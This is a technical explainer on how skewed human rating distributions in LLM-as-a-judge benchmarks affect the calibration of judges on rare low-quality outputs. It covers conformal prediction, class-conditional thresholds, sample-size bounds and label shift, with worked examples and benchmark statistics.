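# Skewed score distributions in judge benchmarks and the calibration of rare low-quality outputs

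## Judge scores, human labels and what calibration means

Human raters are slow and expensive, so many developers of AI systems use another model to rate their systems' outputs. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge", and the model that does the rating is an AI judge. It can be a language model that grades summaries, for example, or a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) that grades answers about charts. A judge is useful only if its grades resemble the ones people would give, so researchers test judges on benchmarks, which are collections of outputs that people have already rated.

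In many of these collections, most outputs are good and have human ratings near the top of the scale, while only a few have low ratings. A judge's average performance on such a collection mostly reflects how it handles good outputs, and can look sound even when the judge fails on the few bad ones. A developer who uses a judge to catch useless or harmful answers cares about exactly those few. Whether anyone can calibrate a judge for them depends first on what a benchmark records and on what "calibrated" means.

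### How a judge benchmark works

The MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark (MLLM stands for "multimodal large language model") is a typical case. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested three judges on 5,717 of the benchmark's items. Each item consists of an image, an instruction, a model's answer, and a score from 1 to 5 given by one human annotator. The judge receives the image, the instruction and the answer, together with a rubric that runs from 1 ("Poor") to 5 ("Excellent"). It writes an analysis and ends with a whole-number score. The benchmark result summarizes how well the judge's scores agree with the human labels.

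In SummEval, a benchmark of 1,600 text summaries, three people rated each summary on consistency, coherence, fluency and relevance. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the mean of the three ratings as the label. This mean is steadier than one person's rating, but it still contains some of the raters' noise, which looks like error by the judge.

Different measures of agreement between a judge and human labels capture different things. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the judges that Kumar and colleagues tested, had a correlation of 0.459 with the human labels. It matched the label exactly on 32.1% of items and came within one point on 70.3%. Its mean absolute error, the average size of a miss, was 1.12 points, and its bias, the average of judge score minus human label, was −0.05. Correlation depends on the relative position of scores, so it can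 be high even if every score is a point too generous. Generous and harsh errors cancel out in the bias, so it can be close to zero even when misses average more than a point.

The same gap appears in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), which compares judge prompts, scales and models. For toxicity ratings on a 1–7 scale, 97% of the judge designs had a mean absolute error above half a point, but only 20% had a bias above 0.2. The paper also ranks judges by Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

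If the human label is either "good" or "bad", the judge can also be summarized by its true positive rate, the share of good outputs it accepts, and its true negative rate, the share of bad outputs it rejects. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) bases its corrections on these two rates. They are the only summaries mentioned so far that measure the judge's performance on good and bad outputs separately.

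A top-heavy distribution has most human labels near the top of the scale and a thin tail of low ones. Statisticians name a skew after the side with the long tail. The textbook chapter *Chapter 13 Skew and kurtosis* calls a distribution with a long left tail "left-skewed" or "negatively skewed", so top-heavy ratings are left-skewed. About 54% of the labels in Kumar and colleagues' benchmark are 4s and 5s, but they describe the labels as "right-skewed", presumably because the bulk of the histogram sits on the right. Because papers about judges can use these terms differently, it is safer to check the counts to see which way the ratings lean.

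### Three meanings of "calibrated"

Some researchers call a judge calibrated when its scores have no systematic bias. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) uses the word this way, and it uses isotonic calibration to correct judges that consistently score above or below the human annotators. This method replaces each judge score with a fitted value that never falls as the original score rises.

Judge scores can match human ratings on average and still give poor estimates of how many outputs meet a quality threshold. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), raw judge scores missed the average human rating by a median of 1.22 points. Shifting all scores by a constant to remove this bias cut the median error to 0.002, but a constant prediction that used no judge did just as well, with an error of 0.001. The shifted scores were also used to estimate the share of outputs that people would rate 7 or higher,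 the level for acceptance. Those estimates were off by a median of 11.2 percentage points and by 35.2 in the worst case.

Calibration can also refer to confidence. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) defines a model f that gives the probability of a positive label as perfectly calibrated if P(Y = 1 | f(X)) = f(X). For example, if a calibrated judge gives each of a set of outputs a 20% chance of being good, about 20% of them should be good. Judges can be far from calibrated. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) examined models that decide whether a text is relevant to a query. In yes-or-no judgments, every model's average confidence was above 95% both when it was right and when it was wrong, so confidence could not be used to detect errors.

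Good confidence calibration does not mean a judge can tell good outputs from bad ones, either. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a constant prediction equal to the overall share of positives is perfectly calibrated. If 90% of outputs are good, a judge that reports "90% likely to be good" for every one of them is perfectly calibrated.

The remaining meaning of calibration applies to methods that report a set of plausible human labels, such as "3 to 5", instead of a single score. Such a method is calibrated if the set contains the actual human label at the stated rate, say 90% of the time. Statisticians call that rate coverage. This meaning deserves the most attention for rare bad outputs because it has a mathematical guarantee that holds for any judge, and we can say exactly what the guarantee leaves out.

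Correct coverage implies neither unbiased scores nor honest confidence. Kumar and colleagues measured all of them on the same items:

| Judge | Mean bias (points) | Items with over 99% confidence in one rating | Exact match with human label | Coverage of intervals built for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic 7B | +0.38 | 25.6% | 32.2% | 90.0% |
| Phi-4 15B | +0.08 | 43.0% | 34.2% | 89.1% |
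| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.05 | 83.0% | 32.1% | 89.8% |

LLaVA-Critic is clearly too generous and Gemini is wildly overconfident, yet both have intervals with coverage almost exactly on target. This is because the method sets the intervals from errors it has observed, so a judge with large errors gets wide intervals. A constant offset may not even widen the intervals. Sheng and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's raw fluency scores on SummEval were off by almost two points on average, but one method still produced intervals 0.92 points wide with 89.4% coverage. That method used human-labelled items to learn how the probabilities the judge assigns to each possible rating relate to the human label, which removes a steady offset, instead of building the interval around the raw score.

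Coverage is also a poor guide to usefulness without the width. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a procedure that achieves 90% coverage while ignoring the data, by returning every possible answer with probability 90% and an empty set otherwise.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) uses the term more loosely. It calls judge ratings "not calibrated" because preferred responses often score above 8 out of 10 and rejected ones score only slightly lower. This describes a lack of spread, which a judge could have with or without any of the faults above.

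### Split conformal prediction on ten outputs

The standard way to build such intervals is conformal prediction, and its simplest version is split conformal prediction. It needs a calibration set of items with both a human label and a judge score. The general version uses half the data to fit a predictive model and the other half to calibrate it. Using a judge's scores unchanged requires no fitting, so every labelled item can go into the calibration set.

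For each calibration item, compute the residual, which is the distance between the judge score and the human label, and then rank the items from the smallest residual to the largest. Here are ten invented items, with judge scores that have a decimal place so that no two residuals tie:

| Rank | Human label | Judge score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
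| 4 | 5 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 5 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 3 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 5 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2 | 3.6 | 1.6 |

The next step is to choose α, the error rate one is willing to accept. With n calibration items, the threshold is the residual at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean "round up". For 80% coverage with 10 items, α is 0.2 and the position is ⌈11 × 0.8⌉ = ⌈8.8⌉ = 9. The ninth residual is 1.0, so the threshold is 1.0.

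Suppose the judge gives 4.2 to a new output that has no human label. The interval is 4.2 ± 1.0, or 3.2 to 5.2, so the set contains the labels 4 and 5. For 90% coverage, the position is ⌈9.9⌉ = 10, the threshold rises to 1.6, and the label 3 joins the set. For 95% coverage, the position is 11, but there are only ten residuals, so the threshold is infinite and the set is the whole scale.

We use n + 1 rather than n because the new output also has a residual, though it is unseen. If the new output is the same kind of item as the ten calibration items, its residual is equally likely to take any of the eleven places in a joint ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the ninth of the ten known residuals is therefore 9/11, or about 82%. In general, coverage is at least 1 − α and, if there are no ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Whole-number scores produce many ties, which can push coverage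 higher. This argument holds whether or not the judge is accurate.

It does depend on "the same kind of thing", technically called exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the calibration items and the new item is the same whatever order they come in. Random draws from a single pool satisfy this. Calibrating on summaries and then judging code violates it, as does adding extra bad outputs to the calibration set, unless the method accounts for the difference.

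The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so coverage with a particular small set can fall well below the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues derive how much long-run coverage varies between sets when the items are independent draws. For ten items and a 90% target, their result implies that roughly one calibration set in nine gives long-run coverage below 80%. With 1,000 items, the standard deviation of coverage is only about one percentage point.

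Human labels on a rating scale are usually whole numbers, but an interval's endpoints need not be, so Sheng and colleagues add a rounding step. Rounding the endpoints inward to the nearest label removes no labels from the interval. Rounding them outward makes the set larger, but can include a correct label that was just outside the interval. For example, an interval from 2.2 to 3.9 contains only the label 3, while the rounded interval from 2 to 4 also contains 2 and 4.

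In the invented example, the 80% threshold covers nine of the ten calibration items. It misses the output that people rated 2, the lowest rating in the set.

### Coverage overall, by group and by human label

Marginal coverage is the share of all outputs whose human label falls inside the set. Group-conditional coverage is that share within each predefined group, such as each type of task. Class-conditional coverage, also called label-conditional coverage, is that share among outputs with the same human label, such as all outputs that people rated 1.

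Split conformal prediction as described above guarantees only marginal coverage. Mondrian conformal prediction guarantees coverage for each group by ranking the residuals separately within each group and giving each group its own threshold. Kumar and colleagues did this after sorting their 14 task categories into easy, medium and hard. It works well because the task category of a new output, such as chart questions, is known before anyone judges the answer, so the method can look up the right threshold.

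Human labels are not available when the judge is in use, so a developer cannot set the bad outputs aside and apply a more cautious threshold to them. The developer can sort outputs by judge score, but this does not produce the same groups as sorting by human label. In the table, the output that people rated 2 had a judge score of 3.6, close to the 3.9 of one that people rated 3.

Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid this problem by testing every label in turn. They calculate the residual as if the candidate label were true, and keep the label if the residual is within a threshold computed only from calibration items that have that label. For the new output with a score of 4.2, at 80% coverage, label 5 stays in the set because it is 0.8 away from the score and the four items with that label give a threshold of 1.0. Label 4 also stays, because it is 0.2 away and its four items give a threshold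 of 0.6. Labels 1, 2 and 3 have too few calibration items to compute a threshold, so the method cannot exclude them, and the set is the entire scale from 1 to 5.

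## What an average guarantee permits in a small group

In the ten-output example, the intervals met their 80% target but missed the output that people rated lowest. A larger calibration set does not remove this problem, because coverage can still be low at a rare quality level while the average stays on target.

### The lowest coverage an average allows

Marginal coverage is a weighted average of the coverage at each quality level. On a five-point scale, let p₁ be the share of outputs with human label 1 and c₁ the coverage among them, and so on up to p₅ and c₅. Then

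marginal coverage = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + p₃c₃ + p₄c₄ + p₅c₅.

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* that setting a target for a sum does not set a target for any one of its terms.

If one level has share p and coverage c, the other levels have a combined share of 1 − p and coverage of at most 100%. A guarantee of 1 − α therefore means that 1 − α ≤ pc + (1 − p), which rearranges to c ≥ 1 − α/p. Since coverage cannot be negative, the lowest coverage the guarantee allows for that level is max(0, 1 − α/p).

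If the bottom level has 11.2% of the outputs and the target coverage is 90%, coverage within that level can be as low as 1 − 0.1/0.112, or about 11%. The intervals could contain the human label for only one in nine of these bad outputs and still reach 90% marginal coverage, provided they contained it for all the rest. If the bottom level has 10% of the outputs or less, the minimum is zero, because the misses that the target allows could include every bad output.

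A judge that rarely gives low scores can produce this worst case. Suppose people gave 80 of 1,000 calibration items a score of 1, and the judge scored all 80 near 4, so their residuals are close to 3. If the judge is within one point of the human label on the other 920 items, the 90% threshold, which is the 901st smallest residual, is at most 1. The intervals then miss all 80 bad outputs and only 19 others.

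Real gaps are often smaller than the bound allows, but they can still be large. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) tested the standard method with a 90% target on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Overall coverage was 89.8%, but it was 99.2% for flamingos and 50.8% for water jugs.

The rarer class often has the higher error rate. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) tested a spam filter with a 5% target error rate, counting an error when the prediction set left out the true label. Over eight random splits, the average error rate was 5.75% overall, 3.64% for legitimate email and 9.06% for spam, which made up about 39% of the messages. Ding and colleagues also cite earlier work on imbalanced data in which the standard method tended to cover the majority class too often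 and the minority class too rarely.

One crude remedy is to raise the coverage target for all outputs. The bound implies that a marginal target of 1 − αp guarantees coverage of 1 − α in any group that makes up at least a fraction p of the outputs. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this solution trivial because it just makes the method more conservative everywhere. To guarantee 90% coverage of a bottom level that holds 2% of the outputs, the overall target would have to be 99.8%, which would also make the intervals for good outputs much wider.

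Calibrating separately for each type of task does not solve the problem either. The guarantee then holds on average within each type, but bad outputs are usually a minority there too, so the same bound applies.

### One threshold per human label

Class-conditional conformal prediction, applied to ten items in the previous section, sets a separate threshold for each human label and tests every label against a new output's judge score. Each threshold is still the residual at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, but n is now the number of calibration items with that label.

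Suppose nine calibration items have the human label 1, and the judge gave them 1.2, 1.5, 1.9, 2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 3.0, 3.3 and 3.8. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the residual at position ⌈10 × 0.9⌉ = 9, which is the largest, 3.8 − 1 = 2.8. Every new output with a judge score of 3.8 or less will then have a prediction set that includes label 1.

The guarantee covers bad outputs even though nobody knows which new outputs are bad, because the method tests every label and so always tests the correct one. Consider a new output that people would rate 1. Its set contains the label 1 exactly when its distance from 1 is within the threshold for 1. That threshold comes only from other outputs that people rated 1, so the usual ranking argument applies within this group, and the label stays in the set with probability at least 1 − α. The tests for labels 2 to 5 affect the size of the set, but not whether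 it contains the label 1.

*Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (Fermanian, Hebiri and Salmon, 2025) describes each comparison as a statistical test of the hypothesis that the new output belongs with the calibration items that have label y. The p-value is the number of those items with a residual at least as large as the new output's, plus one, all divided by n + 1. The method drops a label only if its p-value is α or less.

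In Vovk's spam experiment, this procedure brought the average error rates to 5.10% for email and 5.15% for spam. α can also differ by label, which is useful when one kind of mistake is more serious.

If human labels are just "good" and "bad", a developer can use the method to control the judge's true negative rate. Vovk describes a one-sided rule for spam that limits how often legitimate email is marked as spam. Similarly, a judge can accept an output only when the test rules out the label "bad". A bad output then has at most an α chance of being accepted, so the true negative rate is at least 1 − α on average over calibration sets. The rule doesn't limit how often good outputs are rejected, so it may reject many of them.

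The guarantee limits how many bad outputs the method misses but doesn't limit false alarms, so a set that contains label 1 is not strong evidence that the output is bad. Suppose 2% of outputs are bad, and label 1 appears in the sets of 90% of the bad outputs and 20% of the rest. Then only about 8% of the outputs with label 1 in their sets are bad.

When a judge gives only whole-number scores, the residual for human label 1 on a five-point scale must be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, so a small change in the calibration data can move the threshold by a whole point. The many tied residuals also make sets larger than necessary. Fermanian and colleagues break ties at random, which makes the distribution of the p-values exact.

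### How many bad outputs the method needs

The threshold for a label with n items is finite only if ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ is at most n, which is equivalent to n ≥ 1/α − 1. A label therefore needs at least 9 items for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With fewer, the threshold is infinite and every set includes the label.

The guarantee still holds in that case, but it is useless. If a calibration set has five outputs rated 1, every new output gets a prediction set that includes 1, and measured coverage at the bottom level is 100%. Perfect coverage in the tail may therefore mean only that the tail was too small to calibrate. An excellent answer might get the set {1, 4, 5}, where the label 1 gives no information about the answer. If the developer needs an unbroken interval, that set must expand to the whole scale.

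When a group has exactly the minimum number of examples, the threshold is the largest residual in the group, so one careless human rating can set it. If an annotator gives a 1 to an answer that deserved a 5, and the judge scores it 5, the threshold for label 1 becomes 4 and again excludes nothing.

Random sampling finds bad outputs slowly. If 2% of outputs are bad, a random sample of 200 contains about four on average and has only about a 2% chance of containing the nine needed for a finite 90% threshold. A sample of 450 contains nine on average, but a 95% chance of getting at least nine requires a sample of about 720.

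Han and colleagues simulated this problem with 345 classes, the most common ten times as frequent as the rarest. They wanted 91 labelled items per class and drew 345 × 91 items at random. That total would have been enough if divided evenly, but on average 59% of the classes ended up without a finite threshold. A developer can look for bad outputs deliberately instead of sampling at random, or pool rare labels that have similar residuals, though pooling weakens the guarantee for each label.

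### How much coverage varies between calibration sets

Reaching the minimum count gives a usable threshold but not a reliable one, because each label's guarantee is only an average over possible calibration sets. Each set has its own long-run coverage, which is the coverage it would give over an unlimited number of new outputs with that label.

The distribution of long-run coverage does not depend on the judge if there are no ties and the items are independent draws. Each residual has a percentile among all possible outputs at the same level, and these percentiles are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The threshold is the k-th smallest of the n residuals, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, and its percentile is the long-run coverage. Long-run coverage is therefore the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers, which follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution.

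With nine items and a 90% target, k is 9, so long-run coverage is the largest of nine uniform numbers. It is below 80% only if all nine are, which happens with probability 0.8⁹, or 13.4%. The table compares this case with 19 items and 320 items, the latter being the number of bottom-level items in a calibration set of about 2,860 if their share is 11.2%.

| Calibration items at the bottom level | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance of coverage below 80% | Coverage that 95% of calibration sets exceed |
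|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.0 points | 13.4% | 71.7% |
| 19 | 6.5 points | 8.3% | 77.4% |
| 320 | 1.7 points | under 0.0001% | 87.1% |

Average coverage is 90% in all three rows, but with nine items a developer could easily get a threshold that misses more than a fifth of bad outputs and be unable to tell from the calibration data. If labels 1 and 2 have nine items each, there is a 25% chance that coverage is below 80% for at least one of them. As Ding and colleagues note, a method designed to protect every class can therefore leave many classes with poor coverage when each has few items. Vovk advises avoiding categories with fewer than about 100 items.

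### Guarantees for one particular calibration set

More data narrows the spread, but does not make it likely that coverage meets the target. With 320 items, there is still about a 47% chance that long-run coverage is below 90%, though the shortfall is usually only a point or two. A developer who calibrates once and then uses the result for months may want 95% confidence that their calibration set gives at least the target coverage. Researchers call this stricter guarantee "PAC", short for "probably approximately correct".

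The same argument about percentiles gives the smallest sample that allows the stricter guarantee. Suppose the goal is an error rate of at most 5% at the bottom level. The most cautious finite threshold is the largest of the m residuals. It fails if all m residuals have percentiles below 95%, which has a probability of 0.95ᵐ. To keep this chance of failure to at most 5%, m must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(0.95) = 58.4, or 59 items. The average guarantee needs only 19 items for the same error rate, but with 19 the chance of missing the target is 0.95¹⁹, or 38%. For error rates of 10% and 1%, the stricter guarantee needs 29 and 299 items.

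With larger samples, even the stricter guarantee does not require the largest residual. For 320 items and a 10% error rate, the average guarantee uses the 289th smallest residual and the stricter one uses the 298th, which raises average coverage from 90.0% to 92.8%.

These counts apply to one label. To make the guarantee hold for all labels at once, Han and colleagues divide the permitted 5% chance of failure among the labels and reserve half of it to limit how far coverage overshoots the target. By their formula, a five-point scale needs 51 items per label for a 10% error rate and 104 for a 5% error rate.

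The extra confidence also makes the sets larger. Han and colleagues compared the two approaches on a dataset of 60 human actions, with a 90% target. The stricter method's sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary class-conditional calibration with 79 labelled items per action, and 2.3 times as large with 149. A five-point scale has only five labels, so an increase of that size could produce sets that include all of them.

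### Measuring coverage on a few bad outputs

A developer who wants to check coverage at the bottom level needs a separate test set with bad outputs in it. If that test set is small, the measurement is noisy even when the threshold is good. Suppose long-run coverage is 90% and the test set has 20 bottom-level items. There is a 13% chance that the prediction sets contain the human label for 16 or fewer of those items, which is a measured coverage of 80% or less. If the result is 18 out of 20, a 95% confidence interval for the true coverage runs from 68% to 99%.

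Calibration noise adds to this. Fermanian and colleagues show that, without ties, the number of covered test items follows a beta-binomial distribution, which accounts for chance in both the calibration set and the test set. With nine calibration items and 20 test items, including calibration noise raises the chance of a measured coverage of 80% or less from 13% to 20%. With 320 items in each set, the standard deviation of measured coverage is about 2.4 points, so a measured coverage of 80% against a 90% target would be more than four standard deviations low, and chance would be a very poor explanation.

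Picking out the worst level after seeing the results makes noise look like failure. In one of Han and colleagues' experiments, thresholds that used all the available calibration labels covered only 83.6% on average in the six worst of 60 classes, against a target of 90%. But some classes always look bad by chance when test data are limited. The effect is weaker on a five-point scale because there are so few levels, and it does not arise if the developer decides before testing to examine the bottom level.

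### When the share of bad outputs changes

The share of bad outputs in a benchmark may differ from their share in use. A new version of a chatbot might make fewer mistakes, or users might start asking harder questions. Statisticians call the change "label shift" if the shares of the labels change but the distribution of outputs within each label does not. A judge's scores for the outputs people would rate 1 then have the same spread as before.

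Class-conditional thresholds stay valid under label shift. The threshold for label 1 depends only on outputs rated 1, and its guarantee holds whatever their share. A marginal threshold can lose its guarantee when the shares change. Suppose it gives 99% coverage for good outputs and 9% for bad ones. If 10% of outputs are bad, marginal coverage is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 9% = 90%. Marginal coverage falls to 72% if the share of bad outputs rises to 30%, and rises to 97% if the share drops to 2%, though coverage of bad outputs is still 9%.

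Experimental results agree with this arithmetic. In *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) used white wines graded 5, 6 or 7 for quality. These grades made up 10%, 40% and 50% of the calibration data but 40%, 50% and 10% of the test data, and coverage with a single threshold fell well below the target. *Powerful batch conformal prediction for classification* (2024) reports a similar test with photographs. Birds, cats and dogs made up 10%, 30% and 60% of the calibration images, while each test batch had two birds, three cats and no dogs. Pooled calibration could miss the target by a wide margin, but class-conditional calibration met it.

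Podkopaev and Ramdas also tried a less demanding correction. They kept all calibration items together but weighted each one by its label's share in the new data divided by that label's share in the old data. This restores marginal coverage if the new shares are known, and nearly restores it if they are estimated from unlabelled data. It does not guarantee coverage at each level, so bad outputs can still have poor coverage. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023), which also corrects for changed shares, notes that class-conditional coverage is the stronger guarantee and requires larger sets.

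The difference in size depends on how much calibration data there is. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations with about 350 calibration items, class-conditional sets were larger than ordinary ones when the class shares stayed the same. When the shares changed, they were about as large as the reweighted sets. With only about 100 calibration items, they were larger again.

Because the guarantee remains valid under label shift, a developer can also add extra bad outputs to the calibration set, although doing so would bias a marginal threshold. The added outputs must resemble the bad outputs the judge will score in use. Deliberately garbled answers may be much easier for a judge to recognize as bad than fluent answers with a false claim. A threshold based on garbled answers would then be too small, and the sets would miss more of the fluent bad answers than planned.

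Changes of that kind go beyond label shift, and class-conditional calibration may or may not help with them. When Han and colleagues added noise to test photographs, using a separate threshold for each class raised coverage in the worst of 100 classes from 39% to 67%. When they calibrated on sketches and tested on photographs, coverage in the worst class rose from 46% to 62%, but average coverage in the lowest tenth of classes fell from 87% to 78%, and the prediction sets became almost three times as large. When they moved between two motion-capture datasets recorded with different sensors, coverage in the worst class stayed near zero.

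Han and colleagues also prove that, in general, no amount of unlabelled data from the new setting is enough to find the right thresholds after such a change. A developer who replaces the model under evaluation therefore needs human ratings of the new model's bad outputs, unless there is good reason to think the judge scores them as it scored the old model's.

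## How human labels are distributed in judge benchmarks

To set a separate threshold for bad outputs, a developer needs enough bad outputs with human labels. Kumar and colleagues had several hundred in their benchmark. Other benchmarks also use a five-point scale, but so many of their labels are at or near 5 that few can be at 1.

### Counts in published benchmarks

Kumar and colleagues give the number of items at each quality level in MLLM-as-a-Judge: 641 at level 1, 707 at level 2, 1,263 at level 3, 1,791 at level 4 and 1,314 at level 5. These add up to 5,716, one fewer than the total they report. The distribution is only mildly top-heavy, with a mean of 3.43, a variance of 1.62 and 11.2% of items at the bottom level. A developer who also wants separate thresholds for the 14 task categories would have far fewer bottom-level items for each threshold. A random half of the data would contain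 about 320 such items, or 23 per category if spread evenly.

SummEval's scores are far more lopsided, but mainly on two of its four criteria, consistency (factual agreement with the article) and fluency (well-formed sentences). *ReFeR* (2024) reports that roughly 1,300 of the 1,600 summaries score 5 for consistency and roughly 1,100 score 5 for fluency. *HypoEval* (2025) describes both sets of scores as "highly skewed towards 5".

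*SummEval* (2020), the paper that introduced the benchmark, lists the average expert score of each summarization system. Across the 17 system versions listed, the mean is 4.67 for consistency and 4.68 for fluency, compared with 3.81 for relevance and 3.45 for coherence.

Consistency and fluency have almost the same mean but different tails. A mean of 4.67 is 0.33 points below the maximum of 5, or about 530 points over 1,600 summaries. If 1,300 summaries lost nothing on consistency, the other 300 lost about 1.8 points each and averaged 3.2. On fluency, a similar total loss was spread over about 500 summaries, which averaged close to 4. Consistency therefore has a tail of poor summaries, while most of the fluency losses are probably small. These figures imply a variance of roughly 0.5 to 1.2 for consistency and 0.2 to 1.2 for fluency. They also imply that at most about 130 summaries have the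 lowest consistency label.

In some benchmarks, the labels are not concentrated at the top of the scale. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested judges on samples from seven public datasets. In ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners, only 36.3% of the labels were at levels 4 and 5. ReFeR also uses AGIQA-1K, a set of AI-generated images whose ratings cluster in the middle of the scale, with few at either end. It uses 500 of these images, selected so that their ratings are spread roughly evenly.

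| Benchmark | Items | Human label | Known distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLLM-as-a-Judge | 5,716 | One rating, 1–5 | 641 / 707 / 1,263 / 1,791 / 1,314 at levels 1 to 5 |
| SummEval, consistency | 1,600 | Mean of three ratings, 1–5 | About 1,300 at 5; mean 4.67 |
| SummEval, fluency | 1,600 | Mean of three ratings, 1–5 | About 1,100 at 5; mean 4.68 |
| SummEval, relevance | 1,600 | Mean of three ratings, 1–5 | Mean 3.81; system averages from 3.15 to 4.27 |
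| SummEval, coherence | 1,600 | Mean of three ratings, 1–5 | Mean 3.45; system averages from 2.28 to 4.18 |
| ELLIPSE | Sample | Rounded mean | 36.3% at levels 4 and 5 |
| AGIQA-1K | 1,080 | Mean opinion score, 0–5 | Clustered around 3 to 3.5 |
| AGIQA-1K subset | 500 | Mean opinion score, 0–5 | Roughly even by design |

When human labels are concentrated, at the top of the scale or elsewhere, a judge can score well by giving every reply the same rating. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated assistant replies, Rao and Callison-Burch found that a constant guess matched the human label 60.0% of the time. The three language-model judges in their main comparison matched it between 39.2% and 54.6% of the time.

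ReFeR similarly argues that small models often give uniformly high scores on SummEval, which resemble the human scores and inflate the correlations. Its results only partly support this. The small model Gemma-2-9B had a higher rank correlation with the human scores for consistency (0.474) than Analyze-Rate, an established judging method (0.382). But it also had a higher correlation for coherence (0.560 to 0.533), where the scores are much less concentrated at the top. HypoEval suggests that the skew may have lowered its own performance on consistency and fluency. Comparing the same judges on a balanced subset would test both explanations.

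### Why labels pile up at the top

The three experts who rated SummEval scored the same summaries on all four criteria, using the same scale. If they were simply lenient, coherence scores would be high too. Much of the concentration of high scores must therefore come from what the criteria measure and what the systems were good at.

The instructions define a consistent summary as one that contains only statements the article supports, and a fluent one as free of formatting problems and obvious grammatical errors. A summary without such faults gets a 5 on both criteria, and an excellent one can't score higher. Four of the systems build summaries by copying sentences from the article, which makes factual errors unlikely. They averaged between 4.97 and 4.99 for consistency, but between 3.22 and 4.16 for coherence. Even the human-written reference summaries averaged only 4.47 for consistency,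 lower than 14 of the 17 systems.

The distribution of labels also depends on how strong the systems are. Two weak systems, Improve-abs and a GPT-2 not trained for the task, averaged 3.27 and 3.40 for consistency and account for 60% of the points lost on that criterion. Without them, the mean consistency score would be 4.85. A benchmark made only from stronger systems would have even fewer low scores. Rao and Callison-Burch also found evidence that labels depend on who produced the output. On a set of long answers to questions, a baseline that used only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched 68.1% of the labels, and no judge did significantly better or worse.

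Evidence about lenient raters is harder to interpret. On ELLIPSE, 36.3% of the human labels were a 4 or 5, while each of the five judge set-ups in Rao and Callison-Burch's main comparison gave those scores to at most 4.2% of the items. The raters may have been generous, or they may have followed conventions missing from the judges' instructions. Rao and Callison-Burch explore the second explanation. However, another model they tested matched the labels about as often as individual raters matched each other, so a judge can reproduce the human standard without being told about such conventions.

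SummEval shows that different groups of raters can apply very different standards. Five crowd workers also rated every summary, and their average scores had almost no correlation with the experts' average scores. In one example, the experts gave a well-written summary top marks while the crowd workers rated it as average.

A scale with more room above "good" might spread out the top labels, but the evidence is indirect. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models rate 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Agreement between people and models was highest on the 0–5 scale and lowest on the 0–10 scale. All three scales allowed fractions, and the study compared agreement rather than how many ratings reached the top.

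Filtering outputs before rating is another plausible cause of the skew. A developer who discards empty or garbled answers to save money on annotation removes the outputs most likely to be rated low. Filtering does not seem to explain the skew in SummEval, which picked 100 articles at random and had people rate each system's summaries of them. Kumar and colleagues dropped items from MLLM-as-a-Judge only if the image was missing or the score was malformed.

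### What averaging and rounding do to the bottom level

Like SummEval, DialSumm (a set of 1,400 dialogue summaries) has averaged labels. Each label is the mean of three whole-number ratings from 1 to 5. This mean has 13 possible values, so Sheng and colleagues treat the labels as a 13-step scale. The lowest step is hard to reach because all three raters must give a 1.

Suppose three raters each independently give a bad output a 1 with probability 70% and a 2 otherwise. The probability that all three give it a 1 is 0.7³, or 34%. If 2% of 1,600 summaries are bad, only about 11 of those 32 have a mean score of exactly 1. Splitting the data in half leaves five or six for calibration, fewer than the nine needed for a finite 90% threshold. Real raters tend to agree about obvious failures, which would make the shortage less severe.

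Rounding the mean restores some of these outputs, but it can also add outputs that are merely mediocre. The last column assumes that when an output deserves a 2, each rater has a 20% chance of giving it a 1 and otherwise gives it a 2.

| Rule for the label | Bad outputs that get a 1 | Outputs deserving a 2 that get a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One rating | 70% | 20% |
| Mean of three, unrounded | 34% | 1% |
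| Mean of three, rounded to the nearest level | 78% | 10% |
| Mean of three, rounded down | 97% | 49% |

Rounding to the nearest level does well in this example because it amounts to a majority vote. With an even number of raters, however, the mean can fall halfway between two levels. If two raters give a 1 and a 2, the mean is 1.5, and rounding halves up moves the output out of the bottom level. Rao and Callison-Burch use that rule, and 46.8% of their ELLIPSE labels are halfway cases. The same scores from one judge were on average 0.46 levels below the labels with halves rounded up, 0.23 levels below the unrounded means, and almost exactly unbiased with halves rounded down.

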